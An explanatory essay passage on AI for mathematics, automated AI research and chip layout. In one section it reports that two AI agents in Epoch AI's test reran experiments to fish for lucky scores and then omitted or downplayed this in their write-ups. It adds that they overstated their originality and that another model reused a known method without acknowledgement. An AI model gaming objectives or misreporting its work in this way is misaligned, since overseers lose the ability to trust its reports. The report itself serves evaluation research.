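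One of the problems it solved concerns two sets of numbers: those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those written with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers in the long run. The largest number below 243 in the first set is 121, and the largest below 256 in the second is 85, so no sum lies between 207 and 242. This gap exists because 243, a power of 3, is close to 256, a power of 4. The proof uses ever larger pairs of nearby powers to show that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three of the four missing steps in an early outline. The language model broke the fourth into three smaller steps, which AlphaProof then proved too.

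The full system also keeps a collection of outlines and builds on the best ones, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Lean cannot rank unfinished proofs, so the team had a cheaper language model compare outlines for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings were sometimes a poor proxy for progress. In the best-rated outlines for a sample of unsolved problems, the team often found the whole difficulty hidden in a single gap that restated the original problem in other words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. Other outlines relied on "known results" that the model had made up. Lean prevented both kinds of mistake from passing as a proof.

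| Source of the problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and others, in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

Two of the nine solved Erdős questions had been open for 56 years. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting failed attempts. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The true figure is probably higher, because the system ran for up to 3,000 rounds on problems it failed to solve.

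The team then gave the nine solved problems to simpler systems. A basic version, with only the language model and Lean, solved all nine, though it cost two to five times as much as the full system on the two hardest. AlphaProof searching on its own and the basic version with smaller language models solved none. The comparison favours systems like the full one, because the team chose problems that the full system had solved. Even so, within two years a general language model with a proof checker had outperformed AlphaProof, which DeepMind had trained specially for Lean.

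### Rewards for the right answer

A language model can also learn mathematics without Lean. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, and a program compares its final answer with the known correct answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school competition, suits this method well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

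The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a *base model*, a language model that had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and gave a small additional reward for following the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

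DeepSeek's training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a rarer success has a stronger effect.

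Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. To keep each change small, it maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and clip keeps this ratio between the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a successful attempt stops gaining from that attempt once it has become 20% more likely.

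If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, just as it learns nothing from a factoring checker that rejects every guess. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 100 contains a success. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and it relies on earlier training to ensure there are enough of them.

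### Whether the training adds ability

This reliance on earlier training led to a dispute about what reinforcement learning contributes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts.

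The number of attempts matters. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it has one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

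Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent but did not produce new kinds of reasoning.

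A base model might guess the right number in so many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On most of these problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are very unlikely. Six training algorithms gave similar results. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

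The experiments used models that were small by the standards of leading companies, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues soon argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) supported Yue's conclusion and argued that the training constrains models.

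A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), used Yue's test of repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of a model's ability. The model received guidance from a teacher on those problems, followed by reinforcement learning. Scores rose both for one attempt and for 256, across three families of models, which shows that the loss of range is avoidable. But the result supports Yue's main point as much as it answers it, because the new reasoning came from the teacher and reinforcement learning only made it reliable.

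Whether a solution is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues note that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the claim is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right one time in ten. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the chance to nine in ten per step, the model will solve this one about 35% of the time. Training would then have made a complete solution achievable that was practically out of reach before, even though the base model could already produce each step. Yue's results are therefore good evidence about small models and moderately difficult problems, but they do not show that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its earlier limits.

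### Results from 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model used a modest amount of computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of its chatbot.

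OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. They covered about 45% of the papers, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), a post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after the release. A human reader can miss such an error, but Lean rejects any proof that depends on one.

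One of the results concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Since the 1960s engineers have calculated it with a method that takes about $n\log n$ operations for $n$ measurements. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI showed that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough in linear circuits, the standard model of such calculations, and that no method in this model can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) reports that this result has a Lean proof. For about a million measurements, the new method reduces the operations per measurement from 20 to about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. Those factors will determine whether the method is useful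 on real computers.

Unlike AlphaEvolve's records, the Fourier result includes both a better method and a proof that nothing much better exists. An AI system can therefore use proof to fully optimise some objectives, though somebody has to prove the limit as well as find the solution.

The most famous result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Below ten billion there are 455,052,511, and the formula is off by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the error always stays small, growing roughly with the square root of the number. For ten billion, it guarantees an error below about 92,000.

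Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on elliptic curves with Claude, announced the proof on 20 November. It was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. There is no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

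Alpöge did much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is better evidence of what a mathematician and a general model can do together than of what the model could have done after a single prompt. It is also the clearest example of what an easy and reliable check makes possible, because nobody could have trusted a proof of that length without Lean.

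### What a success rate of 9% means

OpenAI's 372 groups of results come to about 9% of its 4,000 problems, almost the same as the share of OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved. The match is probably a coincidence, because the systems and problems differed and some of OpenAI's results were only partial progress. Still, both figures show that a general model can now solve a sizeable minority of open problems at a cost a university department could afford.

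This strongly supports part of the practical claim. No computer could find these proofs by trying texts in order, so the systems must have learned a great deal about which texts are likely to be proofs. The all-or-nothing reward from a proof checker seems to be less of an obstacle than in factoring, because a model can practise on millions of easier problems and apply what it learns to harder ones.

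It is harder to tell whether more computing would solve the remaining 91%. The chance of success varies enormously between problems. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 9% chance, 50 attempts would solve more than 99% of them. AlphaProof Nexus ran for up to 3,000 rounds on each Erdős question and solved only 2.5% of them, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found diminishing returns from more computing even on the problems it could solve. An unsolved problem might need ten times as much computing or $10^{20}$ times as much, and we can't tell which from a failed attempt. Some problems may have no solution in Lean's system, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

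Open problems also vary in difficulty. Chen and Jiang report on Aletheia, another agent based on Gemini, which examined 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. It solved four by itself and found that nine already had solutions in the literature, which the database had missed. Many experts have tried and failed to solve some open problems, but few people have even read others, so a success rate on a mixed list is a poor guide to the chances of solving any particular problem.

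Better models have so far made more difference than longer searches. With the same search procedure, the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus solved all nine problems using Gemini 3.1 Pro and none using smaller models. In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues described most Erdős problems as out of reach, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory". Six months later, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 9% rate therefore applies only to particular models at a particular budget. It doesn't establish an upper limit or show that more resources will solve the remaining problems.

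### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Even a small convention can change what a statement means. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the result would be negative. The statement that $a-b+b=a$ for all natural numbers looks true but is false in Lean, since 3 − 5 + 5 comes to 5. A contradictory assumption is worse, because anything follows from it. If someone mistranslates a conjecture as a statement about even prime numbers greater than 2, Lean will accept a proof of it, because there are no such numbers.

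Mistranslations like these did little harm during AlphaProof's training, because the system could practise on any precise statement. On an open problem, a mistranslation can lead to a correct proof of the wrong statement. A system that has learned to find the easiest proof will tend to find such mistakes, just as AlphaEvolve found flaws in its scoring programs.

AlphaProof Nexus solved several problems whose formal statements differed from what was intended. Two of the Erdős questions concerned the "density" of a set, meaning the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts higher, this share may settle on a single value or keep rising and falling, so density has more than one exact definition. The system proved both statements under one definition, but experts then decided that a different one was intended. The system proved the corrected versions too. A problem from a list by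 the mathematician Ben Green was similar. The system solved it for functions whose values are real numbers, but Green explained that he had meant complex numbers. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked.

Correcting statements has become a normal part of this research. *h1* (2026) describes a theorem prover that proved eight open conjectures, two of them only after the researchers had corrected the formal statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, each of which has to be a statement that a system can prove or disprove. That format did not suit the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the researchers replaced the question with three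 conjectures, one for each possible answer.

As one defence, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove first that its formal definition of each OEIS sequence gave the right opening terms. This catches many mistakes in the definition, but not a mistake in the conjecture itself, so people also reviewed the statements it proved. In general, people must read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, made this point about the Riemann hypothesis on the day of the announcement. The hypothesis has a compact statement, and two organisations that look after Lean and its library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the next day. The risk of a wrong statement is greater when a system proves hundreds of obscure conjectures, because few people know exactly how each one should be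 stated.

Rewards for correct answers have a related weakness. They check only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues found some cases of this among the hardest problems. Lean prevents this, but only for problems that somebody has written in Lean.

### Starting from human text

Unlike AlphaZero, none of these systems started from the rules alone, although Lean supplies something like the rules of mathematics. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaProof's network was trained first on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical writing, and then on human-written Lean proofs. It practised on translations of problems written by people. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including mathematics, though its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

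The reason is the same as with AlphaStar. A program that typed random tactics would almost never prove anything interesting. Training on human writing makes a model more likely to try promising steps, and reinforcement learning can then improve on that. Nobody has shown that a system could reach research-level mathematics without this start, however much computing power it had.

This dependence affects where the systems succeed. Lean's library covers school-style geometry poorly, so DeepMind used a separate program for the geometry problem at the Olympiad. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed. These gaps may close as AI systems translate more mathematics into Lean. But for the practical claim, human knowledge counts as one of the resources, and it can't simply be bought the way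 computing time can.

People also choose the problems, though this might change. In 1996, a conjecture-generating program called Graffiti posed a conjecture about tree-shaped networks that AlphaProof Nexus later proved. A system could in principle produce its own conjectures and prove them, much as AlphaZero produced its own games. But a reward based only on Lean's checks would be the same for a deep theorem as for a trivial variation on an old one. Chen and Jiang point out that nobody has found a way to turn qualities such as depth or elegance into a reward.

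## AI research: a clear metric with slow and costly trials

Researchers can score a procedure for training a language model by counting the steps the model needs to reach a certain accuracy, and then look for a procedure that needs fewer. This goal is as exact as winning at chess, but testing each idea requires training a model, which can take anywhere from seconds to months.

### What a trial costs

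The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, used a version with a 124-million-parameter model, scored by the number of training steps the model needs to reach a loss of 3.28 on text it has not trained on. At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average.

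Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave each AI agent a machine with eight H200 graphics processors (GPUs). The most successful agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ran 811 experiments in 8.7 days, or about one every 15 minutes. This took 1,670 GPU-hours, about two per experiment. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours. At the agent's rate, running that many experiments on this machine would take almost 1,300 years.

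A large company could use thousands of machines at once, but the compute needed for a trial rises steeply with model size. OpenRSI, a project building a benchmark from larger training tasks, lists the GPU-hours that one training run takes at several model sizes. The last column below shows how many runs would fit into the Fable 5 agent's 1,670 GPU-hours, ignoring differences between types of GPU.

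| Model size (parameters) | GPU-hours per trial | Trials in 1,670 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million (speedrun) | about 2 | 811 |
| 550 million | 17.6 | 94 |
| 1.4 billion | 302.5 | 5 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,932 | less than one |

The leading companies' models are far larger still. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and hope they carry over to large ones. Prime Intellect is not confident that methods from the speedrun would carry over.

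Each score is also noisy, because it depends partly on the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. To claim a record in Prime Intellect's study, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get the average loss below 3.27859, which left roughly one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. That margin implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.0013. If the true losses of two recipes differ by $\delta$, an agent needs about

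$$n \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each before the difference is twice its standard error. For a difference of 0.001 this means 14 runs of each recipe, and for 0.0005 it means 54. Small improvements are therefore the most expensive to detect, and after the early gains most of what remains is small.

Agents can reduce this cost. In 42 runs, they found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss only slightly. Several then compared recipes on a shared seed, which cancels out most of the noise.

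### What the agents achieved at the speedrun

Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models. Agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest human record claim is 2,600. The agents had no internet access but knew that a better method existed. The table, based on figures from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much of the 690-step gap each leading model closed in its best run.

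| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the end | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | not given | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 509 | 3.4 |

Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM 5.2 each closed between 20% and 27% of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, two versions of Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 each closed between 7% and 12%.

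These results are best cases, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or about eight percentage points, at the end of that first day, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between Fable 5 and most of the other models is too large for this variation to explain.

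Nearly all the improvements were to the optimiser, the procedure that decides how to change the model's weights at each step. Agents rescaled the updates, put upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights from late in training. All of these resemble published techniques, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run.

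Most models came up with similar ideas, but they differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models often rejected an idea after testing it with a single seed, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested ideas that had failed earlier whenever the rest of the recipe had changed. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

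Some agents also built quick simulations to avoid full training runs, with mixed results. The starting recipe's optimiser is designed to give an update about the same strength in every direction. Kimi K3 calculated that a common way of doing this left strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and found settings that brought them all within 0.1% of 1. The simulation measured these strengths exactly, but the more even updates gave a slightly worse loss in real training.

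### A test of inventing a method

For InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method and compared the result with a recent human one they had not seen. The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and addresses a weakness of rewards for correct answers. A reward of 0 for a failed program doesn't identify which part was wrong, even when an error message explains the mistake. SDPO gives the model the error message and has it reassess its attempt token by token. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards the better-informed ones, so a single failure can provide feedback on hundreds of tokens.

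*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarised the results of a test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, and no internet access, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had to do all the work themselves, from having the idea to analysing the experiments.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. The part of the method that was within the rules achieved only 15% at similar training times, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

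The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Reporting the best of ten runs of a useless method overstates its score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The reruns were probably reward hacking, scoring highly on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Prime Intellect had seen similar behaviour in earlier experiments, so it fixed the eight seeds and locked the program that checks records.

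Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were, so researchers had to check everything. This checking adds to the resources each trial needs, since human experts' time is often scarcer than GPU time.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. It did not acknowledge this, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

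### Why the same models did so differently

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in the speedrun and 2% in Epoch AI's test. Total computing doesn't explain the difference, because the agent had more GPU-hours available in Epoch AI's test than it used in the speedrun.

The percentages measure different things. Any reduction in steps counts in the speedrun, so an agent can make a lot of progress by combining small gains from known techniques. A change that saves ten steps helps immediately, and the agent can build on it. Epoch AI measured progress towards a gain that came from a new idea. SDPO has several parts that must work together, and a half-finished version may do no better than the existing method, so an agent has fewer small improvements to follow.

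The two studies' findings are therefore more similar than they appear from the headline numbers, since the agents in the speedrun didn't invent a method either. This surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the cause was a limit of the models or of the contest. In its experiments on automated safety research, Anthropic found that automation is "already practical" where a program can grade the outcome. It now sees the main bottleneck as finding metrics that agents can improve without overfitting (doing well on the test without getting better at the real task).

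### A learning rule that a computer discovered

DeepMind had already used a general method to find a new training procedure, though in a very different way. Reinforcement learning needs an update rule, a formula that turns a learner's experience into changes to its weights. People have traditionally designed these rules by hand, but *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their paper in *Nature*, describes one that a computer learned.

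The rule is a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It starts out random, and a large population of agents uses it to learn different games. If $\theta$ stands for an agent's weights and $\eta$ for the meta-network's, the basic process has two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

In the first step, the agent changes its weights to reduce the loss $L_\eta$ that the meta-network defines. In the second, the system estimates the updated agent's performance, $J(\theta')$, and computes how a small change to the meta-network would have improved it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the changes.

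Suppose an agent has one weight, initially 0, and its performance is $-(1-\theta)^2$, which is highest when the weight is 1. The update rule has one adjustable number, $\eta$, and adds $2\eta$ to the weight. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight becomes 0.2 and the performance is −0.64. The derivative of performance with respect to $\eta$ is $2(1-0.2)\times2=3.2$. Because this is positive, the system increases $\eta$, and the next agent learns faster. The real meta-network has many adjustable numbers, but each trial still shows which way to change all of them, whereas a speedrun experiment returns only a score.

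The first version of the rule, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections of games it had not seen. A second version, Disco103, learned from those collections as well as the Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested both versions on further games, including NetHack. Across the benchmarks, the learned rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones, and they improved when the training games were more varied. The agents also learned to predict things without being told to, such as upcoming large rewards.

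In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had used toy problems to learn a rule that carried over to Atari with modest success. The newer rule took far more experience to learn. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a smaller scale, Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play per Atari game, or 34 billion in all. Disco103 occupied 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. *GREMLIN* used 616 GPU-hours, with agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images.

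This is good evidence for the practical claim, because a large company could easily afford the cost and the result is a general training procedure that nobody designed. However, people designed the process that discovered it, including the second step above, and that process did not improve itself. It also relied on games that run quickly on a computer. Each update to a game-playing agent takes little enough compute to repeat enormous numbers of times, which is not true of training a large language model.

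### Too few trials, or a missing ability

The agents in Epoch AI's test probably fell short because they had too few trials or because they lack an ability that more trials would not give them.

The speedrun somewhat supports the first explanation. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so it was still improving, though much more slowly. Locus, an automated research system from the startup Intology, also benefited from a larger budget. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that Locus beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench when it had a huge amount of computing power. In PostTrainBench, agents have to improve an existing language model, which they can do with known techniques, so this result is weaker evidence about invention.

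Several results favour the second explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more speedrun experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap. In Prime Intellect's comparisons, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the agents had equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of output. In Epoch AI's test, models failed to match SDPO even though they already knew about it and so needed no trials to discover the idea.

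A contest whose trials take much less time and compute supports the same conclusion. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which agents had to speed up the training of a small image classifier on one GPU. The best human recipes finish training in seconds. Two of the three models still made mostly shallow changes, while the third, Fable 5, did more.

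On this evidence, agents fall short more because they lack ability than because they have too few trials. The two causes are connected, because an agent that designs better experiments learns more from each one and so needs fewer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies creativity and judgment as current weaknesses, and suggests that a lack of computing power could limit agents once they overcome them.

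Agents can speed up research considerably even if they can't yet invent methods on their own. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. However, companies' internal figures rarely separate the effect of AI ability from that of resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but both the use of coding agents and the supply of computing power had grown.

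A better test would change one thing at a time. Epoch AI could give the same model 30,000 GPU-hours, and then 300,000, on an invention it has not seen. If the model's score kept rising after researchers excluded lucky reruns, too few trials would be the better explanation. If it levelled off far below the human result, the model would be missing something other than trials. Epoch AI could also give human researchers who had not seen SDPO the same 3,000 GPU-hours. If they failed too, the budget was probably too small for anyone.

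## Chip layout: optimising a stand-in for the real goal

A new chip layout, like a new training method, is slow to test. Commercial design software takes up to 72 hours to work out how fast a layout will run and how much power it will use. Researchers at Google avoided the wait by training a program to optimise a quick estimate of a layout's quality. In 2021 they reported that the program, later named AlphaChip, matched or beat human designers. Other researchers have disputed the result ever since.

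### The task and the reward

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. A block can contain a few hundred *macros*, large components such as memory arrays, and millions of *standard cells*, tiny logic gates. The hardest part of the layout is deciding where the macros go. The finished chip should be fast and small and use little power. Nobody can try every arrangement to find the best one, because there are more than $10^{2500}$ ways to put 1,000 components on a grid of 1,000 squares.

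Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, call the design software's measurements the "true reward". They could not train on it directly, because reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take 82 years. They used a proxy objective instead:

$$R=-(W+\lambda C+\gamma D)$$

$W$ is an estimate of total wire length. $C$ is congestion, or how crowded the wiring is in the busiest parts of the layout, and $D$ is density, or how tightly the components fill the fullest parts. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much congestion and density count. The sum in brackets is the *proxy cost*, and lower is better.

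To estimate the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points it joins and adds the width to the height. If the points are (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. Shorter wires tend to make a chip faster and reduce its power use, but the formula doesn't measure speed or power.

Changing the weights can change which layout scores best. The table compares two layouts of BlackParrot, an open-source processor, from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

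| Layout by | $W$ | $C$ | $D$ | Cost with both weights at 0.5 | Cost with both weights at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.066 | 1.053 | 0.755 | 0.970 | 0.084 |
| A human expert | 0.054 | 1.260 | 1.158 | 1.263 | 0.078 |

AlphaChip's layout easily beats the human's when congestion and density are both weighted at 0.5, because it is less crowded, but it loses when both weights are 0.01 and almost only wire length counts. AlphaChip had trained with weights of 0.5 and would have produced a different layout if trained with other weights. The paper by Mirhoseini and colleagues gives 0.01 for both weights. The code that Google later released uses 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers advised Cheng's team to use 0.5 for both. An engineer can only choose between such settings by looking at finished designs. When Mirhoseini and colleagues did this for one block,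 a congestion weight of 0.1 worked best.

### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip treats layout as a single-player game. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest, and a neural network gives the probability of placing each macro in each square that still has room. After the last macro, a simpler program places clusters of standard cells by treating the connections between components as springs. AlphaChip receives a reward only after this step, but the reward is a graded score, unlike the pass-or-fail result from a factoring checker.

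Google's researchers most emphasised using what AlphaChip learned on earlier chips to lay out new ones, as they had in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's TPU chips, then for up to six hours on each new block. Results improved as the number of blocks in the initial training rose from two to five to 20.

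Mirhoseini and colleagues used measurements from the design software to compare AlphaChip's layouts for five new TPU blocks with layouts that had taken human designers months. AlphaChip's worst *timing violation* (a signal arriving too late) was smaller than the humans' on all five blocks. It used less wire on three blocks and less power on three, and had smaller total timing violations on two. These results fit the paper's claim of "superior or comparable" layouts, though "comparable" describes most of them better. AlphaChip also did better than RePlAce, a leading academic program, whose layouts for three of the blocks were unusable.

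### Comparison with simulated annealing

The other rival was simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that does not learn. It starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/t}$, where the "temperature" $t$ falls during the run. If a change raises the cost by 0.001, annealing accepts it 37% of the time when $t$ is 0.001, but only about once in 22,000 times when $t$ is 0.0001. It can therefore escape mediocre layouts early in the run, and later it settles into a good one.

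In Mirhoseini and colleagues' test, annealing ran for 18 hours and still produced layouts with 14% more estimated wire and 24% more congestion than AlphaChip's. By their count, annealing used 2,880 processor-hours and AlphaChip used 1,920. AlphaChip's figure excludes its training on earlier blocks, which took about 19,200 processor-hours by the same count, although many later blocks can benefit from that training.

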